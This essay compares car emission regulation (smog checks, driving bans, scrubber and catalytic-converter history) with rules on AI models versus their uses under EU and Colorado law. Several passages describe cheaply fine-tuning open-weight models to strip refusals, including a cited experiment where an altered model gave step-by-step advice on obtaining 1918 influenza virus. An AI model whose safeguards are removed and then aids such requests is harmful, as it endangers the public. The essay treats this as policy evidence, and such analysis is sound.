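An exhaust standard limits pollution per mile but not the number of miles driven. This matters little when the standard is very effective. If people drive twice as far in cars that emit 99 percent less per mile, pollution still falls by 98 percent. But carbon dioxide emissions per mile fell by only 55 percent between 1957 and 2017, and twice as much driving would reduce that gain to 10 percent. EPA has since repealed the federal limits on greenhouse gases from new vehicles, in a rule that took effect in April 2026. *EPA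 Endangerment Rescission Rewrites Vehicle Rules* (Jones, 2026) reports that the repeal did not change the standards for traditional pollutants.

Old cars are a bigger gap. In Colorado in 2014, vehicles more than ten years old produced 70 to 80 percent of the air pollution from vehicles the state tested. Most of these older vehicles were near or past the age at which in-use testing and recalls stop. Stricter standards can make the problem worse because they raise the price of new cars, which encourages people to keep old ones. Registration fees add to that incentive. The owner of an 18-year-old car pays about $40 a year less than the owner of a four-year-old one, although the older car does about $700 more damage.

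Jacobsen and colleagues calculate that fees based on the damage each vehicle does would be worth around $300 billion, mostly because they would lead owners to scrap the oldest cars. Introducing the 2004 standards a year earlier would have been worth $20 billion to $30 billion. The fees would fall hardest on poorer households, who drive older cars, though these households also tend to breathe more of the exhaust.

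Certification does nothing about congestion, since a clean car takes up as much of the road as a dirty one.

### Inspecting cars in use

About a tenth of American counties require older cars to pass an emissions inspection before the owner can renew the registration. California requires most cars to have a "smog check" every two years. The owner of a car that fails must get it repaired and inspected again.

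In *Technology and the Effectiveness of Regulatory Programs Over Time*, Sanders and Sandler (2018) tested whether these repairs made the air cleaner. Comparing places with and without inspections would mislead, because California introduced inspections in response to bad air. They instead compared air quality with the number of failed cars that had recently passed a second inspection. That number varies from day to day for reasons unrelated to the weather or the local economy, so any change in the air soon afterwards is probably due to the repairs.

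For cars from the mid-1980s or earlier, every 1,000 repairs reduced carbon monoxide by 26 parts per billion and nitrogen oxides by 1.9. Each reduction is about 7 percent of a standard deviation, a measure of how much the readings normally vary. Repairs to newer cars had no meaningful effect, and repairs to cars of any age had little effect on ozone. The programme's benefits fell rapidly between 2002 and 2009 as the old cars disappeared, while its cost stayed about the same, but it was still worth having in 2009.

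Sanders and Sandler's method probably understates the benefits, because it records only cars that failed first, and some owners fix their cars before the inspection to be sure of passing. Singer and Wenzel count such repairs in *Estimated Emission Reductions from California’s Enhanced Smog Check Program*.

The quality of the inspection also matters. Private garages do the work, and some pass cars that they haven't properly repaired. Sanders and Sandler found that repairs certified by low-quality stations didn't make the air cleaner, even when the cars were old. The California Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Smog Check Performance Report 2023* (2023) compares official results with voluntary roadside tests. About 14 percent of cars failed at the roadside within a year of a smog check. The rate was 30 percent among cars that had failed their smog check at first and later passed. Some of those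 repairs may have been real but short-lived.

### Telling people not to drive

The Clean Air Act of 1970 called for state plans to include transport controls in cities that couldn't meet the air standards without them. Few states wanted to restrict driving, so in 1973 EPA itself wrote plans for many large cities, with measures including bus lanes, parking surcharges and inspections. For Los Angeles, where a court had ordered EPA to produce a plan, the agency proposed rationing petrol severely enough to take most cars off the road in the smoggy months.

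The public was furious. In 1974 Congress barred EPA from requiring parking surcharges. Several states refused to run the programmes EPA had designed for them, and federal appeals courts mostly sided with the states. Within a few years EPA gave up most of the restrictions on driving. Hardly any of them took effect, so the episode is evidence about the politics of such controls, but not about whether they would have cleaned the air.

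Since 1989, Mexico City's *Hoy No Circula* ("today it doesn't run") programme has kept most cars off the road one weekday a week, according to the last digit of the licence plate. If everyone had simply left the car at home, up to a fifth of these cars would have been off the roads each weekday. In *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City*, Davis (2008) used frequent readings from the city's monitoring stations and found no evidence that any pollutant he examined fell when the ban began. The number of vehicles in circulation rose, and the mix shifted towards dirtier ones. A household with two cars banned on different days could drive every day, and the second car was often an old one.

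The city extended the ban to Saturdays in 2008. Officials expected this to cut pollution by around 15 percent, but a later study found little evidence of any reduction, Quartz reported. Other cities copied the programme anyway because it is cheap and easy to enforce, according to Conner (2008). About 50 million people came to live under such bans. An article in Resources on Davis's findings recommends tighter emission standards and stricter inspections instead.

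Sanders and Sandler note that driving restrictions elsewhere have had mixed results. Mexico City's experience is mainly evidence against a ban that people can avoid by buying another car. Smog checks became less useful partly because certification had worked so well on newer cars, so their results are also weaker evidence against controlling use than they first appear.

### How a model resembles a car

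A regulator can examine a few dozen new frontier models a year much more easily than it can monitor millions of users. The few companies that make the models also have the engineers to fix the problems it finds.

None of the three state frontier laws requires anything like a certificate. A developer must publish a report when it releases a frontier model but doesn't need an official's approval to release it. The EU's AI Act comes closer for high-risk uses such as hiring software, whose providers will have to show that it meets the Act's requirements before they sell it. This requirement applies to a product with a stated purpose, not to the general-purpose model inside it.

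**Alterations after release** are a problem for both cars and AI models. Anyone who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes far less. Under American law, whether a car may be altered depends on what the alteration does to its emission controls, which is a better test for this purpose. An AI law could similarly ban the sale of software whose principal effect is to remove a model's safeguards, with exceptions for research.

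Enforcing such a ban would be harder than enforcing the one on truck parts. Companies that sell illegal engine software usually lock each copy to one vehicle to stop customers from sharing it, so EPA could estimate the number of altered trucks from sales records. But people often give altered AI models away, and one upload can supply any number of users.

**Testing** is another difficulty that cars and AI models share, because a short test has to predict how a product will perform over years of varied use. Car tests do this tolerably well. Jacobsen and colleagues found that when one type of car emitted 10 percent less than another in the new-car test, it typically emitted about 5 percent less in later inspections. Measurement error explains part of the difference between those two figures. Nobody has comparable evidence that an AI model's score on a safety test predicts the harm it does after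 release.

A regulator could still borrow the practice of testing the worst version in each group. For a model, that would mean removing its refusals and giving it good software tools, since somebody will probably use it that way. The deterioration factor is harder to copy. Engineers can use what happened to earlier cars to estimate how a catalyst will wear. But a model may be able to do more a year after its release, even with the same weights, because users find better prompts and build better tools. To correct for this, a regulator would have to predict those prompts and tools.

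### Where the comparison breaks down

Exhaust pollution, like mercury from a power plant, is an unwanted by-product. A catalytic converter can turn most of it into harmless gases without making the car worse. Jacobsen and colleagues found that exhaust standards didn't change basic features such as horsepower and fuel economy. Limiting an AI model's dangerous abilities, however, would often remove useful ones too.

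Average emissions per mile are a good summary of the harm cars do because all cars pollute. A model's average score is less informative, since a single failure on a request about weapons could outweigh all its other responses. For that kind of risk, who has access to the model may matter more than how it behaves for a typical user. Vehicle certification offers no precedent for restricting access, because it doesn't limit who may drive a car with a powerful engine.

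How well a recall works depends on how the developer releases its model. If the model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can repair or withdraw it for everyone within hours. Car recalls are less effective because many owners never bring the car in. But if the developer has published the weights, it can't retrieve the copies or even find out who has them. A corrected version helps only the users who choose to install it, and people who want the dangerous ability won't install it.

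Old models also differ from old cars. Each generation of cars has been cleaner than the last, and old cars are eventually scrapped, so a rule on new cars slowly cleans up the whole fleet. New models are usually more capable than old ones, and published weights last as long as anyone keeps a copy. Strict rules on new models could encourage people to keep using older ones, much as strict exhaust standards keep old cars on the road, though the older models would become less attractive as their capabilities fell behind. A regulator that certified open-weight models would have to be right the first time, so it would have good reason to require a wider safety margin for them than for models that a developer can still switch off.

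## The case for regulating AI models and the case for regulating uses

Exhaust standards regulate how cars are built and speed limits regulate how they are driven, and hardly anyone thinks that one makes the other unnecessary. But in AI policy, people argue over whether to regulate models or their uses. The European Union and Colorado both have laws aimed at uses, though most of those rules have not yet taken effect.

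### Uses that the EU bans

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI regardless of the model. Since February 2025, for example, companies may not use AI to build facial recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet, or to infer their employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

The newest ban covers "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude ones. It began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Nobody may sell, operate or use an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, or that makes child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect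 Today* (2026).

General image generators can make such pictures too, so the ban affects more than dedicated apps. Companies may sell AI systems in the EU only if the systems have adequate safeguards against this kind of abuse (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026), so the ban on a use is also partly a rule about product design.

### High-risk uses

The Act allows other risky uses if they meet certain conditions. One list of these uses covers eight areas, including hiring, credit, education, policing and border control. A second list covers AI inside products that already have to meet safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

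A company can claim an exemption for a system in one of the eight areas if it decides that the system poses no significant risk. Tools that profile individuals can't use this exemption, which rules out nearly any software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission wanted to stop requiring companies that claim the exemption to register their systems in an EU database, but the final law kept a lighter form of the requirement, according to the law firm Freshfields.

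Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. The provider must manage the system's risks throughout its life, check the training data for bias, write instructions, and design the system so that a person can oversee and override it. For most of the listed uses, the provider itself assesses whether it has done all this and signs a declaration. It must monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents.

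The *deployer*, such as an employer or a bank, must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties for the listed uses had been due to apply in August 2026. The Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk only on May 19 of that year, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), so companies would have had less than three months to work out whether the rules covered them. A compute threshold has many faults, but regulators can apply it without a long guide to what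 counts as hiring.

### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk uses of AI in 2024. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and it also called for annual impact assessments. It never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, and in spring 2026 a federal magistrate judge froze enforcement at both sides' request, according to the legal news site LawFuel. The legislature then voted by large majorities to replace the law, and the governor signed the new one on May 14.

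The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces the Colorado AI Act, applies from January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could still delay it (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected it to start on time (*A view from DC*, 2026).

According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments and mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions and let them object. It applies to companies of any size and covers any tool that "materially influences" a decision about someone's job, education, home, loan, insurance, health care or essential public services.

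California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's, but they exempt many small businesses and cover only tools that replace human judgement. If a manager studies a tool's ranking and the applications behind it, then decides for herself, California's rules probably don't cover the tool, though Colorado's do if the ranking affected the outcome.

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a problem before suing. Draft rules published in October came with a promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that such a promise isn't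 binding.

### A hiring tool, from model to employer

In the earlier recruiting example, a software firm built a tool on another company's general-purpose model, and the tool ranks a qualified woman lower. Colorado calls the software firm a "developer", while the EU calls it a "provider".

| | EU AI Act | Colorado, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| **Model developer** | Must document the model for firms that build on it, with further duties if the model poses systemic risk | Usually no duties, unless it offers the model for decisions of this kind |
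| **Software firm** | All the provider's duties, from December 2027 | Must tell employers about intended uses, kinds of training data, known limitations and important updates |
| **Employer** | Oversight, logs and notice to applicants, from December 2027 | Must give notice, explain rejections, correct errors and offer human review |

Suppose the woman applies for a job in Denver in February 2027. The employer must tell her that it uses the tool, which it can do with a prominent notice on its jobs page. If the employer rejects her, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the part the tool played. She can then ask for the tool's name, its maker and the kinds of data it used. If the data wrongly show that she left her last job in 2019, she can have the date corrected but has no right to have the score corrected.

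She can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change it, and must look at the original evidence and not simply defer to the tool.

These rights would help her with a mistake about her own record. They probably wouldn't reveal that the tool ranks women lower, because she sees only her own case. If she suspects this and sues under Colorado's discrimination law, the court must divide fault between the software firm and the employer. The firm is liable only if the employer used the tool as the firm intended. Neither can use a contract to shift the cost of its own wrongdoing to the other.

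The employer may not know about the bias either. Suppose the tool recommends 50 percent of men and 45 percent of equally qualified women. If 20 men and 20 women apply, chance alone typically moves the gap by about 16 percentage points, so the employer could not tell a 5-point gap from chance. A software firm with a thousand such customers could pool results for 20,000 men and 20,000 women. Chance would then move the gap by only about half a point, and the bias would be obvious.

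The software firm could also submit the same application twice and change only the applicant's sex. It can do this without seeing inside the model, so it is the best placed of the three to find the problem and usually to fix it. The EU's rules reflect this. Colorado's new law requires the firm to disclose only the limitations it knows about, and a firm that never tests its tool for bias may have none to disclose. The threat of a discrimination suit gives the firm some reason to test, but the repealed duty of care would have given it more.

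The model developer can still cause problems by updating the model. The tool may then rank people differently, and earlier bias tests may no longer be valid. Colorado's law requires the software firm to tell employers about important updates, but it usually doesn't require the model developer to tell the software firm, so the firm needs a contract that requires the developer to do so.

### Arguments for regulating uses

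Frazier and Reddie (2025) write in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* that an experienced driver taking a heavy Ford F-150 pickup down a narrow street at 10 miles an hour is much less dangerous than a teenager driving a small Fiat at 90. Both drivers must obey the same speed limits, whatever the size of their engines. Frazier and Reddie think AI law should similarly depend on where and how people use a model.

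This is a good argument against using size as the only measure of danger, but a weaker one against regulating the product, because both vehicles had to meet safety and emission standards before anyone could drive them.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, that a model often lacks the information needed to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. For example, a fraudster can request an ordinary marketing email and add the malicious link afterwards. The request looks the same as an honest one, but an email service can check the link.

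Frazier and Reddie's second argument is that small models cause many of the most common harms, including bias, false answers and disinformation. A hiring tool can discriminate with a model trained with a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations, or with a simple statistical formula. Colorado's law covers such a tool whatever the size of its model. The frontier laws don't, so a company could avoid them by choosing a smaller model.

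They also worry that strict compute thresholds could hold back research in fields such as climate modelling and public health, where large models might do a lot of good and little harm. This would be a serious objection to requiring a licence for every large training run. It is a weaker objection to the present American laws, which leave researchers free to train large models and reserve their heavier duties for big companies.

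Another advantage of regulating uses is that existing agencies know many of the industries concerned. A medical regulator knows what a dangerous misdiagnosis looks like, and a banking regulator knows how lenders assess borrowers. Colorado's law draws on this knowledge by exempting medical devices that the federal Food and Drug Administration oversees, accepting compliance with the state's own rules on insurers' algorithms, and letting a lender use a notice required by federal credit law if it contains the necessary information. A new agency for AI models would have to learn all these fields or leave them to others.

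Knowing an industry is not enough when the important facts concern the model. Frazier and Reddie give the example of a model trained mainly on English-language medical literature from North American hospitals, which might perform badly on records from rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa. Spotting the mismatch requires both the clinic's knowledge of its patients and the developer's knowledge of the training data.

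Frazier and Reddie propose that AI companies disclose what kinds of data they trained on, how old the data are, and how the model scores on tests of bias. A federal centre, or an industry body like the one that gives video games their age ratings, would then rate models for particular uses. The ratings would concern uses, but the developer would have to supply most of the information. Frazier and Reddie also accept that a compute threshold could help decide which models need closer scrutiny, so they are less opposed to model-based rules than their paper's title suggests.

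### Arguments for regulating models

Some harms can happen before anyone outside the developer uses a model. A thief can copy the weights as soon as training ends. Employees may let a new model write code or run experiments on the company's own computers, where it could do damage. A rule that takes effect when the model is sold would come too late to prevent either harm.

A legislature could deal with some of this by listing AI development as a high-risk use. But only a few companies develop frontier models, so such a rule would cover much the same companies as a model-based law or an entity-based law triggered by, for example, research spending, and would differ little from either in practice.

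The law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that regulation should cover AI as a technology, starting in research and development, and not only its particular applications. They stress that training often produces abilities nobody planned. ChatGPT's developers trained it to work with language, for example, and users later found that it could play chess well. A list of high-risk uses has to anticipate what people will do with a model, which is difficult when even its developers may not know what it can do.

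Somebody who plans a crime also won't notify a regulator of the intended use. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked a language model from Meta how to obtain live 1918 influenza virus so they could release it. The model refused. The researchers then spent about $200 training it further to remove its safeguards, and the altered model gave step-by-step advice. Meta had spent an estimated $5 million training the original.

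The experiment shows the limits of both kinds of rule. It doesn't show that the model would have enabled an attack, because, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge, instructions are not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. A law on uses could punish the attacker afterwards but couldn't undo a pandemic. A law that only required the developer to build in refusals would also have failed, because anyone with the weights could remove the refusals for $200. The developer's last good opportunity to prevent misuse was before it released the weights.

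There are also far more deployers than developers. Colorado's law covers every employer, landlord, lender and school in the state that uses a tool of this kind for such decisions. For the first year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the law, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. The department can assign other staff, but it can't inspect more than a tiny share of those decisions. By contrast, a regulator could question every frontier developer in the country several times a year.

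These numbers are easy to overinterpret. A regulator can easily find the developer, but the developer may know nothing about a biased hiring decision made with its model in Denver. And a regulator enforcing hiring law doesn't need to visit thousands of employers if it can examine the perhaps few dozen software vendors that supply them.

### Who can prevent the harm, and who knows enough to

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should often put the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply. This test is useful for AI, but the party also needs enough information to act. The answers below are rough judgements, since nobody has measured most of these costs.

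| Harm | Who can probably prevent it most cheaply | What they can see | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool ranks women lower | Software firm | Results from all its customers | Use-based |
| A clinic relies on a model trained on very different patients | Clinic, with help from the developer | Its own patients, but not the training data | Use-based, with disclosure by the developer |
| A thief copies a model's weights | Developer | Its own systems | Model-based |
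| A model does damage inside the company that built it | Developer | Its own tests and records | Model-based |
| Someone asks a model on the developer's servers for help with a weapon | Developer | The request | Model-based |
| Someone asks a downloaded model for the same help | Developer, before release | Its test results, but not later requests | Model-based |
| A criminal uses AI to trick someone into sending money | Bank | The payment | A rule on payments |

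Each side is most persuasive about the harms its own rules would handle best. Frazier and Reddie write mainly about bias and unreliable answers, while Arbel and colleagues open with the example of a deadly virus. The harms in the model-based rows tend to be rare and severe, so a regulator can't wait to see how often they happen. Biased hiring is common enough to measure, so a regulator can correct its rules as evidence comes in.

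Neither approach suits fraud very well, because fraud is as hard to trace as farm runoff and a developer often can't recognise it from a user's request. Britain's rule requiring banks to reimburse most victims is more promising than a duty on model developers.

Sexual deepfakes are the hardest case because people make them in several ways. In late December 2025, xAI added picture editing to Grok, its general-purpose chatbot, and users then made and shared huge numbers of sexualised images of women and girls on X (Seck and Maier, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, 2026). xAI ran Grok itself, so it could have blocked the requests. For a system like that, a duty on the company that runs it would probably work well, whether the law called it a rule on models or on uses.

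Operators of dedicated nudification sites do not want to block such requests. When the EU's ban took effect, nine of the ten leading sites were still online there, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million of them from the EU. It is much too soon to call the ban a failure, but the one site that appeared to have gone offline was subject to Estonian law, which suggests the ban will be harder to apply to operators outside the EU.

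Closing a site also leaves its model available to other sites. The research group AI Forensics audited image tools on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and applications, and found that only 3 percent moderated their own output, The Next Web reported. The frontier laws don't help here because their compute thresholds were set for the most powerful general-purpose models, and an image generator can do this kind of damage with far less computing.

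It may therefore be easiest to act through the websites and app stores that distribute the tools. There are few of them, they have legitimate businesses to protect, and they can remove a tool for everyone at once. The Commission has already asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to stop nudification tools from spreading. However, distributors couldn't rely on a tool's description and would have to test the tool itself. At least one of the tools on Hugging Face that AI Forensics examined had never been advertised for adult use.

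## Effects on innovation

Critics often say that regulating AI models or their uses will hold back innovation. Carmakers gave similar warnings about pollution limits in the 1970s, and researchers have since had time to test such claims. A rule can change how much firms invent, what they invent, and whether anyone uses the result, but these don't always change together. For example, London power stations were removing sulphur from their exhaust as early as 1926, but American power plants had only three commercial units that did so in 1971, according to *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005).

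### What a fixed limit rewards

Suppose a coal plant would emit 10,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year without controls, and the law requires it to remove 90 percent. The owner installs a scrubber, which usually sprays the exhaust with a limestone mixture that absorbs the gas, and emissions fall to 1,000 tons. An engineer then invents a scrubber that removes 95 percent but costs $40,000 more a year to run. It would keep another 500 tons out of the air, but the owner already complies with the law and gains nothing by buying it.

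Now suppose the owner needs a permit for every ton, and permits trade at $100. The better scrubber frees 500 permits, worth

500 × $100 = $50,000

so the owner comes out $10,000 ahead. A tax of $100 a ton would have the same effect. If the price fell below $80 a ton, the better scrubber would no longer be worth buying.

A fixed limit still rewards some inventions. If a new scrubber removes the same 90 percent for $60,000 a year less, the owner keeps the savings under either system. In theory, fixed limits should lead to cheaper controls, while permits or taxes should lead to controls that are cheaper, more effective or both.

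Plant owners may avoid installing better equipment if they expect officials to respond by tightening the pollution limit. Companies that sell scrubbers, however, benefit from a tighter limit because their customers have to buy new equipment.

The legal scholar David Driesen doubts that trading increases the total reward for invention, and Taylor and her co-authors find his argument persuasive. Suppose a second plant can remove its last 500 tons only at $400 a ton. Under a fixed limit, it must spend $200,000, so it would be eager to buy an invention that halved that cost. Under trading, it buys the first plant's spare permits for $50,000 instead of the invention. Trading therefore reduces the second plant's reason to innovate, although it gives the first plant more.

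### Scrubbers before and after trading

In 1990 Congress replaced the 90 percent rule with tradable permits for sulphur dioxide. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001) uses this change to test the theory on 180 scrubbers at American coal plants. Patents on sulphur controls peaked before trading began and did not recover after 1990, which at first seems to contradict the theory.

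But the scrubbers that plants installed did become more effective. Under the old rule, 44 percent of new scrubbers removed exactly 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide and only 17 percent removed more. Nearly all the rest, which removed less than 90 percent, were at plants with emissions low enough to qualify for a laxer requirement. Of the scrubbers installed under the 1990 law, 73 percent removed at least 95 percent.

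Popp then estimated what the patents contributed, allowing time for new ideas to spread and old ones to become obsolete. Patents from before 1990 lowered the cost of running a scrubber but had almost no effect on how much sulphur it removed. Each year's patents from the 1990s raised removal by about 1.6 percent. The result held even when Popp assumed that a patent took 17 years to have its full effect, which suggests that it wasn't just due to 1970s inventions being slow to reach the plants.

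Taylor and colleagues are more impressed by what happened before 1990. Until 1970, inventors filed no more than four American patents a year on sulphur controls, although the government had been paying for research since the 1950s. After Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, the number never fell below 76. Public research spending explains only 4 percent of the variation in patents from year to year. New laws, together with one serious attempt to pass a law in 1987, explain 39 percent, or 64 percent in a narrower set of patents. Those last two figures may overstate the laws' effect, because the researchers had to judge how long inventors would go on responding to each one, but the jump around 1970 is hard to explain except as a response to the new law.

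Many improvements to scrubbers came only after plants had installed them. Early scrubbers clogged so badly that workers sometimes cleared them with jackhammers or dynamite. Power companies gradually learned to hire chemical engineers and to train specialist operators. At 88 plants with long records, running costs fell by 17 percent each time the total electricity generated with scrubbers doubled.

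By 1989 the best scrubbers already removed 95 percent of sulphur dioxide, and most of the fall in construction costs had happened. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the history doesn't show emissions trading to be better for innovation than traditional rules. They add that the 1990 law destroyed the expected market for cheaper but less effective "dry" scrubbers, because many power companies found it even cheaper to buy low-sulphur coal.

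The two accounts are largely compatible. Manufacturers could build a 95 percent scrubber before 1990, but few plants had a reason to buy one until removing each extra ton of pollution was worth money. The accounts differ on whether the older patents helped to make the later scrubbers cleaner. Permit prices were also around $100 a ton, well below the expected $250 to $350, which reduced the reward for inventing anything. This wasn't a failure of the policy, because power companies could cut pollution by buying different coal instead of new machines. According to Popp, switching fuels produced about 55 percent of the reduction in 1995.

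Rules also affected which technologies inventors worked on. In the early 1970s, inventors filed more and more patents for washing sulphur out of coal before burning it. Commercial versions removed less than 30 percent of the sulphur, so they did little to help plants meet the stricter rule EPA issued in 1979, and patents on them fell steeply. Hounshell, who also worked on the scrubber study, found that new controls for nitrogen oxides in Japan, Germany and the United States likewise appeared only after strict rules did.

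### Research across whole industries

Inventing ways to comply may take a firm's researchers away from work that is more useful to the firm. The business scholar Michael Porter argued in 1991 that the overall effect can still be positive, because regulation can push a country's firms to innovate and so help them compete with foreign firms. The strongest version of this idea, now known as the Porter hypothesis, holds that firms overlook profitable improvements until a rule forces them to look. A weaker version holds only that firms will invent ways to comply, at a cost to themselves that exceeds the benefit.

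Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, tracked what American manufacturing industries spent on research and on complying with pollution rules. When an industry's compliance spending rose, its research spending rose soon afterwards, but they found little sign that the industry obtained more patents.

The extra research may have produced improvements that nobody patented, or it may have displaced work that would have led to other patents. The data are also rough. If General Motors patents an electronic controller for fuel injectors, the official figures probably count the patent under electronics. Compliance spending is an imperfect measure of strictness too, because a firm that finds a clever way to comply spends less. Jaffe and Palmer say they were looking for broad patterns, not testing Porter's idea. The patterns fit the weaker version of his idea better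 than the stronger one.

### The catalytic converter

The best-known law to demand an invention is the Clean Air Act of 1970. It required new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 1975, and 90 percent less nitrogen oxides by 1976. No car on sale could meet these limits. Edmund Muskie, the law's chief sponsor in the Senate, said that Congress would ask industries to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that the requirement "could prevent continued production of automobiles" (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007, *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*).

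*Technology forcing*, a term lawyers and economists use, means setting a standard that firms cannot meet with existing technology (Gerard and Lave, *Experiments in technology forcing*, 2007). The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) adds that somebody should already have shown, at least experimentally, that the technology needed to meet the standard works.

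Carmakers had met earlier, milder limits mostly by adjusting the engine. Some of these adjustments made cars use more fuel and drive worse, which encouraged owners to tamper with them. A catalytic converter instead cleans the exhaust after it leaves the engine, by passing it over small amounts of metals such as platinum. Lead in petrol ruins the catalyst, so in 1974 EPA began to require unleaded petrol in new cars with converters. This began the removal of lead from American petrol, according to *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*.

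The Act allowed EPA to suspend the standards for a year if carmakers couldn't meet them. EPA struggled to judge whether they could, because a legal settlement had barred the companies from sharing emissions research since 1969 and nobody knew how far the technology had advanced. *Establishing the State of the Art*, a study of the episode, describes how EPA found out through its own assessments and hearings.

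EPA at first refused a one-year suspension. In February 1973 a federal appeals court sent the decision back, finding that EPA had not answered the carmakers' evidence that the technology was unavailable, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). Time magazine reported that EPA then granted the extra year but set tough interim standards, which angered carmakers and environmentalists about equally. In 1977 Congress moved the deadlines again, to 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for the other two pollutants, and relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1 gram a mile.

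Carmakers adopted catalysts anyway. The share of new American cars with the first type rose from zero in the 1974 model year to 81 percent in 1975. A more advanced "three-way" catalyst, which also controls nitrogen oxides, became widespread in 1981.

Lee and colleagues counted 2,098 patents on car emission controls between 1970 and 1998. The number rose sharply in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade as the deadlines were postponed, and stayed below 50 a year until new rules approached in the late 1980s. The trend in car patents overall doesn't explain this pattern. The delays may not explain all of the fall, because the industry may have worked out the basics of the three-way catalyst by the mid-1970s and needed the remaining years to perfect it.

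Carmakers and their suppliers were able to try competing approaches because Congress had set an emissions target without dictating how to meet it. Honda redesigned its engine, while Ford and General Motors developed different kinds of catalytic converter.

Legislators can't always get the inventions they demand. In 1990 California required carmakers to start selling zero-emission vehicles, then had to scale the rule back because carmakers couldn't build the vehicles at a reasonable price. Gerard and Lave compare the car emission rules with a 1969 airbag mandate and argue that the results of such policies depend heavily on how officials carry them out.

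This history weakens the objection that strict AI safety standards must wait for proven safeguards. A legislature can set a deadline before a safeguard is proven, provided that somebody can measure the result. It may be possible to measure how well filters prevent misuse, but not yet how well a safeguard prevents deception. Postponing a deadline could also be riskier than it was for cars, because a developer can't recall a dangerous model after publishing its weights.

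### Why old plants stayed open

Strict rules for new power plants can keep old ones running, just as exhaust standards for new cars can keep old cars on the road. Suppose an old coal plant makes electricity for $40 a megawatt-hour and emits 10 units of pollution. A replacement would cost $38 a megawatt-hour, including construction, and emit 5 units, so the owner plans to build it. A new law then requires replacements to emit only 1 unit, which raises the cost to $45. The owner keeps the old plant, and pollution stays at 10 units. If the law had instead required a cut to 3 units, at a cost of $39, the owner would still have had reason to build the replacement, and pollution would have fallen to 3 units.

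*Grandfathering* exempts what already exists from a new rule. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set national emission standards for new power plants but not for most existing ones. According to Resources for the Future, a research institute, an old plant lost its exemption under later rules only if a major renovation would significantly increase its emissions. Owners therefore had a reason to patch up old plants rather than rebuild them.

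In their book *Struggling for Air*, Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke call the exemption the Act's "tragic flaw" and argue that it encouraged power companies to run old plants well beyond their expected 30-year lives. Oren (2016), in *Struggling for Context*, thinks they are almost certainly right but unfair to Congress. In 1970 coal seemed to be losing out to oil and nuclear power, and Congress could not have foreseen the 1973 oil embargo or the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It also could not have foreseen that in 1977 environmentalists and producers of high-sulphur coal would together secure a rule that led EPA to require scrubbers at all new coal plants. That rule did more than anything else to make replacing old plants expensive.

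Oren also doubts that national standards for old plants would have achieved much, given the political power of the companies that owned them. In 1972 Congress ordered EPA to set standards for power plants' cooling-water intake pipes, which kill large numbers of fish, but EPA didn't do so until 2004. The warning is fair, but the acid rain programme of 1990 did get existing plants to cut their emissions. Oren's points about foresight are a reason not to blame the legislators of 1970, but the lesson for anyone writing such a law now is the same.

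### AI systems already in use

The EU's AI Act has an exemption much like the one for old power plants. High-risk systems already on the market when its requirements take effect are mostly exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A firm that sells hiring software could therefore have a reason not to redesign an old tool, even if the redesign would make it fairer. Giving existing systems a later deadline to comply would avoid this problem better than an open-ended exemption.

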